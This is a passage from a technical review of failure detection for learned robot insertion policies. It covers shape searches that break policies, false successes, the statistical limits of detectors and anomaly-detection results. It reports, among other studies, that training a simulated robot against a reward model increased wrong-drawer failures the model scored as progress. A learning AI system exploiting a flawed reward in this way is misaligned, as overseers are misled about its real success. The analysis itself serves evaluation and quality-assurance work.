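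*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes these habits to training datasets made of separate subsets that each contain little variety, so that unrelated features appear to go together. For example, one production line might supply only grey plugs with a long clip and another only black plugs with a short one. A policy trained on both could learn to choose its push by the plug's colour, and it would choose wrongly if a supplier changed the colour of the plastic.

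### Searching for shapes that break a policy

In the experiments described above, the researchers chose the shape changes in advance. Goel and colleagues instead searched for part shapes on which a policy fails. They call the method Geometric Red-Teaming, after the practice of testing a system by trying to make it fail.

The search starts from a mesh of small triangles representing the part's surface. The user marks some triangle corners as handle points, which the search can move, and others as anchor points, which should stay in place. A vision-language model can propose the handles instead. It receives four views of the part with numbered points, suggests groups of handles, and ranks them by how realistic the resulting shapes would be and how likely those shapes are to make the policy fail. Its proposals were sometimes poor for manufactured parts such as USB connectors, so the researchers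 also chose handles by hand.

The software spreads the change over the mesh, because moving only the handle points would leave spikes in the surface. It gives each triangle a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how the triangle stretches and turns. A solver finds the corner positions that best fit all the matrices while holding the anchors in place. The software adjusts the matrices until the handles are close to their new positions.

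Next, the policy tries to insert the deformed plug in simulation. Its weights are frozen, so it can't learn from the attempts. The simulator runs 128 insertion trials per shape from different starting positions, and the share that succeed is the shape's score. Each round tests ten shapes and keeps those with the lowest scores. The software copies these, randomly moves half of their handles a little further, and tests the new shapes. Ten rounds require up to 12,800 simulated insertions. One search took between half an hour and four hours on a single graphics card, depending on the policy and the size of its observations.

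Goel and colleagues write the problem as

θ* = arg min J(π, D_θ(M)), with θ in Θ and D_θ(M) in G(M)

Here M is the original mesh and π is the frozen policy. θ is the set of handle movements, with three numbers per handle, and Θ contains all the values of θ the search may consider. D_θ(M) is the mesh after those movements, and G(M) is the set of physically plausible versions of the part. J is the policy's success rate in simulation, and "arg min" means the value of θ that makes J as small as possible. The result, θ*, describes the most damaging shape. In practice, the search tries at most 100 shapes and may miss worse ones.

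A second version of the search limits the average distance that the handles move. If a proposed shape exceeds the limit, the software scales down all the handle movements by the same factor.

### What happened to the plug

The researchers report the largest relative drop in success that each search found. The state-based policy inserted the normal plug in 96% of simulated trials, so a relative drop of 74% means a success rate of about 25%. A second policy, which also received 500 surface points computed from depth-camera images, inserted the normal plug in 86% of trials.

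| Choice of handles | Drop, state-based policy | Drop, policy with surface points |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 67.4% | 77.7% |
| By hand | 73.95% | 71.7% |
| By hand, with limited deformation | 60.9% | 43.4% |

With the limit, the state-based policy's success rate would still fall to about 37.5%, so the search could cause failures without large deformations. Without the limit, the policy that could observe the plug's surface did no better overall. Shape information is evidently not enough if training never required the policy to use it.

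Picking the worst of up to 100 shapes exaggerates the drop somewhat, because some shapes score badly by chance. But with 128 trials per shape, chance can't account for a fall from 96% to 25%. In a separate comparison on grasping household objects, moving the handles randomly produced a worst-case drop of 65.1%, compared with 76.3% for the full search, which means much of the drop came from changing the shape at all.

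The researchers printed two of the damaging plugs in plastic and tried each 40 times on a real arm. They also retrained the state-based policy separately on each shape, along with the normal plug.

| Policy and setting | Normal plug | Shape 1 | Shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, simulation | 96% | 25% | 45% |
| Original, real arm | 90% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Retrained on shape 1, simulation | 87.5% | 87.8% | Not reported |
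| Retrained on shape 1, real arm | 85% | 90% | Not reported |
| Retrained on shape 2, simulation | 96% | Not reported | 93.8% |
| Retrained on shape 2, real arm | 95% | Not reported | 82.5% |

The real-arm results are the most convincing part of the study. Success on shape 1 fell to nine of 40 trials, close to the simulated prediction, and these trials were independent of the search that selected the shape. The simulator had modeled the contact well enough to identify a real weakness.

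Retraining restored success to 90% and 82.5%, but each policy had practised on the same shape used to test it. Goel and colleagues don't report how the policy retrained on shape 1 handled shape 2, or how either handled a new shape. The second policy's success rose from 31.3% to 81.3% after retraining, but again this was on the five damaging shapes it had practised on. The policies could learn the shapes, but these results don't show that retraining prepares a policy for the next batch of plugs.

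Retraining may also have hurt performance on the normal plug, the part a factory would handle most often. In simulation, the policy retrained on shape 1 succeeded with the normal plug 87.5% of the time, down from 96% before retraining, so it failed about three times as often. The researchers nevertheless write that performance on the normal plug stayed intact.

It is less clear why the altered shapes made the policy fail, and the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't explain it. One of their photographs shows the deformed plug rotating in the gripper when it touches the socket. In a demonstration on a USB plug, a dense set of anchors kept the connector head almost unchanged, while the rest could deform. The failures may therefore have come largely from how the gripper held the plug's body, which was also the weak point in *AugInsert*.

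A policy that senses contact may be less vulnerable. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained an insertion policy entirely in simulation on one hexagonal peg, without giving it the part's shape. Unlike the state-based USB policy, it received the forces on the gripper's fingertips, and training varied the sensor readings and the physics. On a real robot, it succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight unseen insertion tasks. A policy trained on one part can evidently work on others if it can correct its motion by touch.

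This result also covers only task success. Ma and colleagues count an insertion as successful when the part is aligned and reaches a prescribed depth. In a deeper socket, a policy could pass this test and still leave a clip open.

### What a station would have noticed

Goel and colleagues count how often the policy failed, but not how often a failure would have been mistaken for a success. A plug that rotates in the gripper and hits the rim of the socket will usually stop short of its end position or raise the force, so ordinary limits on travel and force could catch many such failures. The experiment included no station check, so the escape rate for the two damaging plugs is unknown. It could be close to zero despite the poor success rates.

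Some plugs counted as successes may also have been unseated. In simulation, a plug could finish up to 3 mm above the base of the socket and still pass. A second condition limited the mean distance between four pairs of points on the plug and socket, but the paper gives that limit as 0.15 m, which would exclude hardly anything near the socket and may be a misprint. A clip that stopped half a millimetre short would meet both conditions.

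The deformations also differ from the variation that a drawing permits. The limit applies to the average movement of the handles, whereas a drawing limits particular dimensions. If three handles move 0.1 mm and a fourth moves 1.7 mm, the average is 0.5 mm, so a 0.5 mm limit would accept the shape even if the fourth handle lay on a surface with a tolerance of 0.05 mm. In this study, a shape is "plausible" if it still looks and behaves like a plug, so a supplier's quality inspector might reject both of the damaging shapes.

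The search also leaves out much of the variation described earlier. It deforms the plug but not the socket, and does not vary friction or stiffness. The software replaces each mesh with a set of simpler solid pieces before simulation and printing. This simplification may be accurate enough to reproduce a plug that rotates in the gripper, but a study of clip engagement would have to show that it changes the critical surfaces by much less than their tolerances.

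### Changing the objective

To look for silent failures, the search needs a different objective. The one below is an inference from these experiments, and none of them tested it:

θ* = arg max P(C = pass, Y = bad | π, θ), with θ in T

C is the result of the station check and Y is the true outcome. The vertical bar means "given", so P is the probability that policy π makes a bad joint that passes the check when the parts have properties θ. T is the set of part combinations that the drawings allow, and "arg max" picks the combination with the highest probability. Here θ lists measurable properties, such as plug width, socket depth, clip stiffness and friction, instead of handle movements.

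This probability is the escape rate for parts with those properties. It also depends on the check's recall, so a high failure rate alone doesn't make it large. In an invented example, 1,000 simulated runs with each of three part combinations give these results:

| Parts, all within the drawing | Good joints | Bad joints the check catches | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal plug and socket | 970 | 25 | 5 |
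| Widest plug, narrowest socket | 300 | 695 | 5 |
| Nominal plug, deepest socket | 800 | 20 | 180 |

Geometric Red-Teaming would choose the tight fit because it has the lowest success rate. But most of those plugs jam and the station rejects them, so the deep socket is a much greater danger to the customer. Adding tight-fitting plugs to the training data would reduce scrap but might not reduce silent failures.

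*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) already uses a search with two conditions. It looks for places to put an extra object that maximise a measure of harm from the policy's behaviour while keeping the task achievable. It also counts runs in which the robot completed the task but behaved unsafely, which a search for failed tasks alone would miss. The experiments cover hazards such as damage to the robot in simulated household scenes, not the quality of assembled joints, but the problem has a similar structure.

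Rare failures make the changed search harder. If parts with certain properties produce a silent failure once in 1,000 runs, 128 trials will usually contain none. Most candidates would then score zero, leaving nothing to guide the search. Goel and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their drawer-opening experiment by measuring how far the drawer moved instead of recording only success or failure.

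A graded score for a connector could be the smaller of two distances, each divided by its normal variation to put them on a common scale. The first is the margin by which the assembly passes the nearest station limit, and the second is the amount by which the clip misses its required position. The score is positive only if the check passes and the joint is bad. For example, suppose two assemblies both pass the check with a margin of 1. If the clip is engaged with 2 units to spare in the first and 0.5 in the second, the scores are −2 and −0.5. Both joints are good, but the second pair's higher score can guide the search toward similar parts.

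The simulator would have to model the clip bending and snapping into place, not just the final depth of a rigid plug. It would also need to include the station's actual limits, including sensor noise, and calculate separately whether the clip has engaged. If the same depth reading determined both C and Y, a passing joint could never be bad, and the search would find nothing.

The simulated parts also need to match the real ones. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026), a security study, trained grasping policies on falsified collision shapes, the simplified surfaces that a simulator uses to calculate contact. The policies succeeded in about 89% of simulated trials with the falsified shapes, but their success rate fell by an average of 56 percentage points with the true shapes. An outdated model of a socket could hide failures in the same way without an attacker, because training and simulated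 testing would share the same error.

Nominal parts can cause more escapes than the worst permitted parts because they are far more common. If the deep socket in the example accounts for one part in 10,000, its 18% silent-failure rate adds 18 escapes per million assemblies. Nominal parts, at 0.5%, would add almost 5,000. To estimate a line's escape rate, an engineer therefore has to weight each combination's silent-failure rate by how often the combination occurs in production. The worst-case search is useful for choosing which parts to test at the station first.

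An engineer could then have those parts made, measure them to confirm they meet the drawing, and run them through the real station. The test would need enough assemblies to detect a low escape rate, and someone would have to examine the clip in every assembly that passed.

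## Simulated episodes that the robot wrongly logged as successes

Studying silent failures directly requires both the check's result and the true outcome of every attempt. Bedi recorded both in simulation, then tested how well a second detector could find the failures that the first check had passed. The study can't show how often a learned policy produces such failures, because a script controlled the robots. It also compares how much evidence of the failures remains in the joint data and in a camera image.

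### How the failures arose

Bedi used two tasks from a simulator of ALOHA, a robot with two arms. In the transfer task the robot passes a cube from one arm to the other, and in the insertion task it puts a peg into a socket. Before each attempt, Bedi shifted and turned the object at random, by amounts on the scale of 1.5 cm and 15 degrees for the cube and 0.5 cm and 5 degrees for the peg. The friction coefficient also varied, from 0.15 to 0.9. Only the change in friction counts as part variation, because the shifts and turns are placement errors and the objects kept their dimensions.

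Some attempts then failed because of the physics. Relabelling some good recordings as bad would have been quicker, but a detector trained on those recordings would learn the relabelling rule instead of the signs of a real failure.

Each attempt received two labels. The robot's success flag, which stands in for a station check, came from a simple rule on joint data. The true outcome came from the object's position relative to its target, which Bedi read from the simulator and withheld from the detectors. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts, all of which the flag had passed. Of these, 238 transfers (47.6%) and 159 insertions (31.8%) were false successes. These shares exclude the attempts that the flag rejected, so they are not escape rates.

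In most of the transfers wrongly logged as successes, the cube ended up in the wrong place, and in a few the robot dropped it. All the insertions wrongly logged as successes ended with the peg unseated. Bedi doesn't report how far the pegs were from full insertion, so there may be few near misses like the clip that stops half a millimetre short.

### What each detector found

The joint-data detector used 39 numbers per attempt. Bedi combined the velocities of the 12 arm joints into one overall speed at each time step, then summarised that speed over the whole attempt by its root mean square (an average that gives more weight to large values), peak and standard deviation. The other 36 numbers were the same three summaries for each joint. The 39 numbers include no joint positions and no information about when a movement happened.

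The camera detector used three numbers from a rendered image of the final scene: the area of the pixels with the object's colour, and the horizontal and vertical position of their centre. The detector is much simpler than the image-based judges that assess a whole scene.

Both detectors were sets of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the earlier ones' errors. Bedi tested them on 150 attempts per task that were not in the training data. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

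| Task | Detector | False successes found | Good attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Joint data | 69 of 71 (97%) | 2 of 79 (2.5%) |
| Transfer | Final image | 70 of 71 (99%) | 1 of 79 (1.3%) |
| Insertion | Joint data | 31 of 48 (65%) | 19 of 102 (18.6%) |
| Insertion | Final image | 45 of 48 (94%) | 1 of 102 (1.0%) |

Adding camera images to joint data barely improved detection in the transfer task. In the insertion task, it caught 14 more false successes and produced 18 fewer false alarms.

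Bedi also built a detector that added force to the joint data, but left it out of the results because it made no measurable difference. The paper doesn't explain why, but contact forces may also disturb the joints, in which case the velocities already contained the same information. A detector can pick up even tiny disturbances in a noise-free simulator. On a real robot, sensor noise could hide them in the velocities while a force sensor still registered the contact, so this result is weak evidence against force sensing in practice. The test was also so small that detecting one more or one fewer false insertion changes recall by two percentage points, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

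### How far the numbers carry over

Bedi warns that the transfer failures were ordinary physical failures that a loose success flag logged as successes. Losing or misplacing the cube changes the load on the arm and therefore how the joints move. These failures were silent but not semantic, so only the insertion task tests the harder case of semantic failure.

The velocity differences were also tiny. Bedi divided each attempt into blocks of 100 time steps and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. It was close to 1 throughout the transfer task and above 1.3 throughout insertion, both normally considered large. But in the first transfer block, the averages were 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones, in normalised units. A difference of 0.001 gives a d of 0.99 only because the spread was also about 0.001. If sensor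 error shifted each attempt's average at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01, d would fall to about 0.1.

Bedi therefore treats the 97% and 65% figures as optimistic upper bounds. The evidence for this is weaker for insertion, because the paper gives absolute differences only for two blocks of the transfer task. In the second block, the difference was 0.007, or almost 4% of the average, which might still be detectable with more noise.

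Bedi thinks sensor noise strengthens the case for a camera. But the simulated images were clean too, and the object's colour was easy for software to isolate. A black plug in a black socket, partly hidden by the gripper, would be harder to measure. If one pixel covers a millimetre, a plug that stops half a millimetre short appears only half a pixel from its fully inserted position. The 94% may therefore be optimistic as well.

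The script also casts doubt on the detector's results because it steered the arm towards the peg's true position. Shifting the peg therefore changed the arm's path, and the size of that change was related to whether the insertion succeeded. The detector may partly have recognised difficult starting positions instead of unseated pegs. The transfer data support this explanation, because true and false successes already differed in the first 100 time steps. The arm was probably still approaching the cube then, and a cube it had not yet lifted could not have changed its load. A learned policy, or a program that ignores the object's position, would produce different traces.

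The study covers only two tasks, with one or two types of failure per task, and uses one random seed (the starting number for the computer's random draws). Bedi suggests repeating it with several seeds, realistic sensor noise and learned policies, and with objects that shift inside the gripper without disturbing the arm. Joint data would be least likely to reveal the failure in that last case, which is also realistic, since shifted grips caused the *AugInsert* policy to fail most often.

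### The limit on what a signal can reveal

If good and bad assemblies produce the same readings, no detector can separate them, however much data it trains on. The total variation distance measures how far the two sets of readings differ. For a signal with a limited number of possible readings, it is

TV = ½ Σ |p_bad(x) − p_good(x)|

where p_bad(x) is the share of bad assemblies that give reading x, and p_good(x) is the share of good ones that do. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no reading in common. For every detector that uses the signal,

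recall − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies this inequality to software for detecting AI-written text, but the inequality holds for any signal. In a hypothetical example, a station records the peak force of 100 good and 100 bad assemblies, all of which passed the check.

| Peak force | Good assemblies | Bad assemblies | Bad minus good |
|---|---|---|---|
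| Below 20 N | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| 20 to 25 N | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| 25 to 30 N | 35 | 20 | −15 |
| Above 30 N | 15 | 5 | −10 |

Flagging a row adds its bad assemblies to the recall and its good ones to the false alarms, so the gap between the two rates is largest when the detector flags exactly the rows with a positive difference. These are the rows below 25 N, and flagging them gives 75% recall and 50% false alarms, a gap of 25 points. The formula also gives 25 points, which is half the sum of the absolute differences (50 points). It halves the sum because both columns add up to 100, so the positive and negative differences have the same total size.

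A neural network that received only these four force bands could not widen the gap between the share of bad assemblies it flags and the share of good ones. To reach 94% recall, it would have to flag at least 69% of the good assemblies. A detector can reach this limit if its designer knows the two distributions. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), a mathematical paper on detecting hidden structure in networks, uses the standard result that the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 − TV. In the example, the detector misses 25% of bad assemblies and flags 50% of good ones, for a sum of 75%.

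Apart from sampling error, the distance is at least as large as a detector's measured gap. Bedi's camera detector had a gap of 93 points in insertion, so the distance for its three image numbers was probably at least about 0.9. The joint-data detector had a gap of 46 points, but the distance for the full joint recordings could be much larger, because reducing a recording to 39 summaries can discard information but never add any. A detector that kept the timing of each movement might find some of the 17 false insertions that the joint-data detector missed.

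A detector can miss many failures that could be found in the data already recorded. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) asked AI agents to write programs for games and other software tasks, along with checks to detect when a program stopped working. In the arcade game Seaquest, the checks missed 52% of the failures, whereas a simple rule that counted successes in the same records missed 7%. An engineer whose detector performs poorly should therefore try other features of the existing recording before concluding that the station needs another sensor.

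If a new sensor is needed, its own total variation distance can indicate how much it would help. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) proves that, for two independent signals, the distance for the pair is at least that of the first signal alone and at most the sum of the two. Adding an independent force reading with a distance of 0.02 would therefore raise the limit by no more than two points. But signals from the same assembly are often related, and the pair's distance can then exceed the sum. For instance, a force of 25 N might be normal at one depth and abnormal at another.

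The distance between readings from good and bad joints, like a second detector's recall, has to be measured on assemblies that passed the station check. Jammed plugs can make force look like an excellent signal, but the check already removes them, and the unseated plugs that pass may have almost the same forces as good joints. Part variation can reduce the distance further. If friction differs between batches, the forces of good joints spread out and may overlap with those of bad ones.

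### How many alarms are right

Even a detector with a gap of 93 points can raise mostly false alarms when bad assemblies are rare. In Bedi's insertion test, 45 of the camera detector's 46 alarms were right, but almost a third of the attempts were bad. Suppose a factory uses a detector with the same rates, rounded to 94% recall and 1% false alarms, on 10,000 assemblies that have passed the station check. If 1% of them are bad:

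| | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad assemblies | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| Good assemblies | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |
| Total | 10,000 | 193 | 9,807 |

Only 94 of the 193 alarms, or 49%, are right. In general, with b as the share of bad assemblies, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

If one assembly in 1,000 is bad, the detector raises about nine right alarms and 100 false ones.

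The detector is still useful in the first case, because an inspector can find 94 of the 100 bad assemblies by examining 193 instead of all 10,000. The 99 unnecessary inspections are easier to accept if each one takes ten seconds than if someone has to cut the joint open. The joint-data detector would be much harder to use, because at its rates it would raise about 65 correct alarms and more than 1,800 false ones.

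The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on one false alarm among 102 good attempts. A true rate of 5% would also fit that result and would mean 495 false alarms on the same line. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an engineer would need about 3,000 good assemblies without a false alarm.

### False successes as training data

A false success can do further damage if the robot's own attempts become training data, because imitation learning copies a motion that left a plug unseated as faithfully as one that seated it properly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that collecting data this way scales only when outcome labelling and scene resets are reliable.

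Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts, the station rejects the jammed plugs, and an engineer retrains the policy on every attempt that passed. Suppose also that the new policy produces outcomes in the same proportions as its training data.

| Outcome | First policy | Kept for training | New policy, per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good joint | 800 | 800 | 941 |
| Jammed plug, rejected | 150 | 0 | 0 |
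| Unseated plug, passed | 50 | 50 | 59 |

The true success rate rises from 80% to 94%, and the share that the station passes rises from 85% to 100%. Silent failures also rise from 5% to almost 6%. Another round would change nothing, because the check no longer rejects any attempts.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, using a reward model, a network that scores an attempt from camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true outcome raised success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. On a real arm, success rose from 10.8% before training with the reward model to 17.5% afterwards, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%.

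Luo and colleagues explain that most failed attempts made little progress and scored low, whereas opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The problem was not apparent from the reward model's overall AUROC of 0.850, but its AUROC for successes against wrong-drawer failures alone was 0.539, close to chance. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced this reward model, describes a comparable failure with an older reward model, in which the trained robot often dropped corn into the dish rack instead of the pot.

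Wrongly accepting the same kind of failure again and again can do more harm than wrongly accepting failures at random. In the simulations in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adjusted a scripted controller to match the attempts that a vision-language model had accepted as successes. For comparison, they kept the number of wrong acceptances in each round the same but assigned them to failures at random. In one setting, a cube ended up behind a tray in 15.4% of final attempts with the model's own errors and in 1.2% with random errors. The difference was clear in only four of eight settings. A station check may well make the more harmful kind of error, since a limit on force and travel that passes one unseated plug in a deep socket will tend to pass the next one too.

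In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) deliberately made a simulated gripper open too early in 40% of the demonstrations. The resulting policy succeeded in 36.0% of attempts, compared with 62.7% for one trained on clean demonstrations. Bedi attributes the drop to the early release being the same wrong command each time, whereas shaky movements scatter around the correct one and average out.

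Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, spoiled 64 of 80 demonstrations in the same way, and the resulting policy succeeded only 3.3% of the time. A policy trained on just the 16 clean demonstrations reached 93.3%. A normal dataset would contain a much smaller proportion of bad data, and a dropped object is an obvious failure, so neither experiment shows how a few unseated plugs would affect a policy.

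Cleaning the data is harder than ranking the demonstrations by quality. In the second experiment, filtering with the score that best separated good from bad demonstrations (AUROC 0.804) led to a policy with 13.3% success, while filtering with another score (AUROC 0.638) led to 90.0%. But every filter kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations, including at least 44 bad ones, and it is hard to see why removing the other 20 should have helped so much. The comparison between filters needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

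A stricter filter can also lower the success rate. In one setting that Guan and colleagues tested, a very high acceptance threshold reduced final success from 91.4% to 72.8% because it discarded many good attempts. At an assembly station, a filter that rejects every unusual force curve could remove most of the good joints made with unusual parts, leaving even fewer examples of those parts for training the next policy.

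An imperfect filter can still be better than none. In *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (2025), a simulated robot improved over several rounds when general vision-language models selected its training data, and gained little without any filter. But the success rate can rise while the share of silent failures also grows, as in the plug example. An engineer can check for this by opening a random sample of passed assemblies before using the recordings for training. If 50 of the 850 passed assemblies are bad, a sample of 50 will include at least one bad assembly about 95% of the time.

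## Force signals from a learned plug insertion

Bedi's robots followed a script in a simulator with noise-free sensors. *Anomaly Detection for Generic Failure Monitoring in Robotic Assembly, Screwing and Manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Fraunhofer IPK, a German institute for production technology, in which a real robot used a learned policy to plug a cable into a stove connector. It was a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of movements. A separate network monitored the robot's motion and force, and stopped the arm when the readings looked abnormal.

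The researchers trained the monitoring network only on good runs, 20 of them for the plug. Unlike Bedi's detectors, it didn't need labelled failures, which a new station doesn't have, and it could in principle flag faults that nobody has recorded. The researchers also tried the method on two tasks that didn't use a learned policy, screwdriving with position control and polishing with impedance control, which makes the arm yield like a spring.

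### Copying normal readings

The network is a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. For the plug, each time step had 11 readings: three each for the gripper's position, velocity and force, and two for the gripper fingers. With a window of 100 time steps, the network compresses 1,100 readings into 15 numbers. It can rebuild the window accurately only if the readings follow patterns it learned in training, such as the force rising as the plug slows down in the socket.

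"Variational" means that the network produces a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ for each of the 15 numbers, and training draws a random value from that range before rebuilding the window. In its standard form, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

where x is the window, x̂ is the copy, and the sum runs over the 15 numbers. The first part penalises inaccurate copies. The second is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, and it discourages the network from storing each training window as an isolated point.

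After training, the anomaly score is the difference between a window and its copy, called the reconstruction error. *OOD-RL-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations, explains the premise that a model trained only on normal data should copy normal patterns more accurately than abnormal ones.

Grambow and colleagues set a threshold for each signal without using any failed runs. They ran the network on good runs that it had not trained on and took the largest error in each signal. If one reading exceeds its signal's threshold, the whole window counts as abnormal. For example, if the force error never exceeded 1.8 N on those good runs, an error of 2.5 N would stop the robot even if the position and velocity looked normal.

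### Results for each fault

The researchers staged each fault and marked the abnormal time steps by hand. For each fault, the table gives the AUROC and two F1 scores. One F1 score uses the threshold set from good runs, and the other uses the best threshold for that fault, which an engineer could find only with recordings of the fault. The force range is the difference between the highest and lowest force in a run, averaged over runs.

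| Fault | Force range | AUROC | F1, threshold from good runs | F1, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plug insertion (normal range 7 N)** | | | | |
| Person disturbs the arm | 8 N | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Missing plug | 0.2 N | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Misaligned plug | 11 N | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Different connector | 11 N | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Wrong target pose | 6 N | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
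| **Screwdriving (normal range 37 N)** | | | | |
| Screwdriver misses the hole | 32 N | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Blocked hole | 31 N | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Missing thread | 33 N | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Missing screw | 27 N | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| **Polishing (normal range 28 N)** | | | | |
| Person disturbs the arm | 36 N | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Simulated defect | 31 N | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Displaced object | 28 N | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
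| Different surface | 28 N | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Wrong sandpaper | 32 N | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

The paper's summary is more favourable than this table. It reports reliable detection, with an AUROC above 0.96, for plugging and screwdriving failures "such as incorrect or misaligned parts and obstructed targets". The examples it names fit that claim, but three of the nine faults in those two tasks scored well below 0.96. The summary also says that subtle polishing faults remained undetected, but an AUROC of 0.14 is worse than that, because normal windows had higher anomaly scores than abnormal ones in 86% of comparisons.

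### Why AUROC and F1 disagree

On the different connector, AUROC is 0.98 but F1 is only 0.71. The threshold accounts for part of the gap, since the best threshold would raise F1 to 0.81. The rest arises because F1, unlike AUROC, depends on how common abnormal windows are.

Suppose a detector flags 94% of abnormal windows and 7% of normal ones. With 100 abnormal and 1,000 normal windows, it raises 94 correct alarms and 70 false ones, and its F1 is 0.71. With 1,000 of each, it raises 940 correct alarms and still 70 false ones, and its F1 is 0.94. Abnormal windows can be scarce even in a failed run, because the approach to the socket may look normal.

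The F1 of 0.21 for the wrong target pose is poor, whether the errors were mostly false alarms or missed windows. The detector could have caught every abnormal window with only about 12% of its alarms correct, or raised no false alarms but caught only about 12% of the abnormal windows. No single threshold suited both this fault and the different connector. One tuned on all the plug faults together raised the score for the wrong pose to 0.47 but lowered the score for the different connector to 0.26.

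A high F1 can also be misleading. With the wrong sandpaper, the best threshold gives an F1 of 0.93 despite the AUROC of 0.14. If 87% of the windows in those recordings were abnormal, a detector that flagged every window would have 100% recall and 87% precision, and therefore the same F1 of 0.93. Grambow and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that F1 gives too little weight to false alarms.

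These scores are also calculated per window rather than per assembly. One alarm stops the robot, so a low false-alarm rate per window can still interrupt many good runs. If a run has 200 windows and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 63% of good runs will be stopped. The true figure would be lower because overlapping windows tend to raise false alarms together, but an engineer would still need the false-alarm rate per run to judge the detector.

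### Faults that look normal

Grambow and colleagues attribute the poor polishing results to the large variation in normal force. The average variance of the force in a normal run was 28 N² in polishing and 3 N² in plug insertion, or standard deviations of about 5.3 N and 1.7 N. Both the different connector and the wrong sandpaper increased the average force range by 4 N, which is more than two standard deviations for plug insertion but less than one for polishing. Plug insertion had the smallest variance of the three tasks, although its learned policy might be expected to make the forces less regular.

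Large normal variation can explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.14. The choice of windows may explain the lower value, though the published results are not enough to tell. If nearly all of the polishing counted as abnormal, the few normal windows may have come from the approach and first contact, when readings change quickly and are harder to copy.

An autoencoder can also miss a fault because it reconstructs the faulty signal too accurately. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that some networks accurately reconstruct inputs far outside their training data, so even obvious anomalies can go undetected.

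Suppose that in every good run the force on the plug rises by 10 N per millimetre, up to 20 N at a depth of 2 mm. An autoencoder whose middle layer holds a single number can store the depth and calculate the force from it. If the plug jams at 1 mm and the force climbs to 30 N, no single stored depth fits both the depth and force readings, so the error is large. But if the network extends the same straight line beyond 2 mm, it can perfectly reproduce a reading of 30 N at 3 mm, although no good run went that far. It can also reproduce the readings from a plug that stops at 1.5 mm with a force of 15 N, because every good plug passes through that state.

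In the last case, the only abnormal thing is that the plug stays at 1.5 mm, so a detector needs information about time to catch the failure. For the wrong target pose, the AUROC of 0.78 came from windows of 500 time steps, while windows of 50 or 100 steps gave averages below 0.4. Adding the time since the start of the task to the other signals also helped. But comparing window lengths in this way requires recorded failures, so the result relies more on failure data than the training method suggests.

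### Good runs that look abnormal

Adding training runs did not always improve the detector. When the researchers tested all the plug faults together, the AUROC was 0.73 with two training runs, 0.85 with five and 0.86 with ten, but fell to 0.78 with 15 or 20. They suggest that the recordings varied in quality and that the additional runs increased the variation in the training data. A network copying a wider range of good runs may copy each one less accurately, or it may learn to copy some faulty ones too. The drop could also depend on which runs the researchers happened to add, which they could check by repeating the test with different selections.

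If the detector is trained only on nominal sockets, it may flag every good joint in a socket that is half a millimetre deeper. Adding deeper sockets to the training data would reduce these false alarms, but it would also make a plug that stops half a millimetre short of its seat look more normal to the detector. The study staged faults but did not deliberately vary the good parts, so its results can't be used to judge how serious this trade-off is.

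In live tests, changes in the arm's starting pose caused false alarms. The network's inputs include the gripper's absolute position, so a run that starts 2 cm to one side may contain positions missing from the training data. A learned policy can correct for the new start and seat the plug properly, but the copying error may already have exceeded the threshold before the plug reaches the socket. The researchers suggest allowing for more variation in some stages of the task than in others. The signal with the largest error also did not reliably indicate the cause, since a displaced part often caused errors in signals other than position.

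Setting the threshold at the largest error from a few good runs adds to the problem. With nine such runs, the next good run has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the threshold. If several signals each have their own threshold, that run has more chances to raise a false alarm. Conformal thresholds, covered in the next section, use similar reasoning to control the false-alarm rate.

A detector could instead compare the measured force with what the policy expects in the current scene. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, trained a policy to predict the coming forces along with its movements, based on camera images and the arm's current pose and force. The error at time t is

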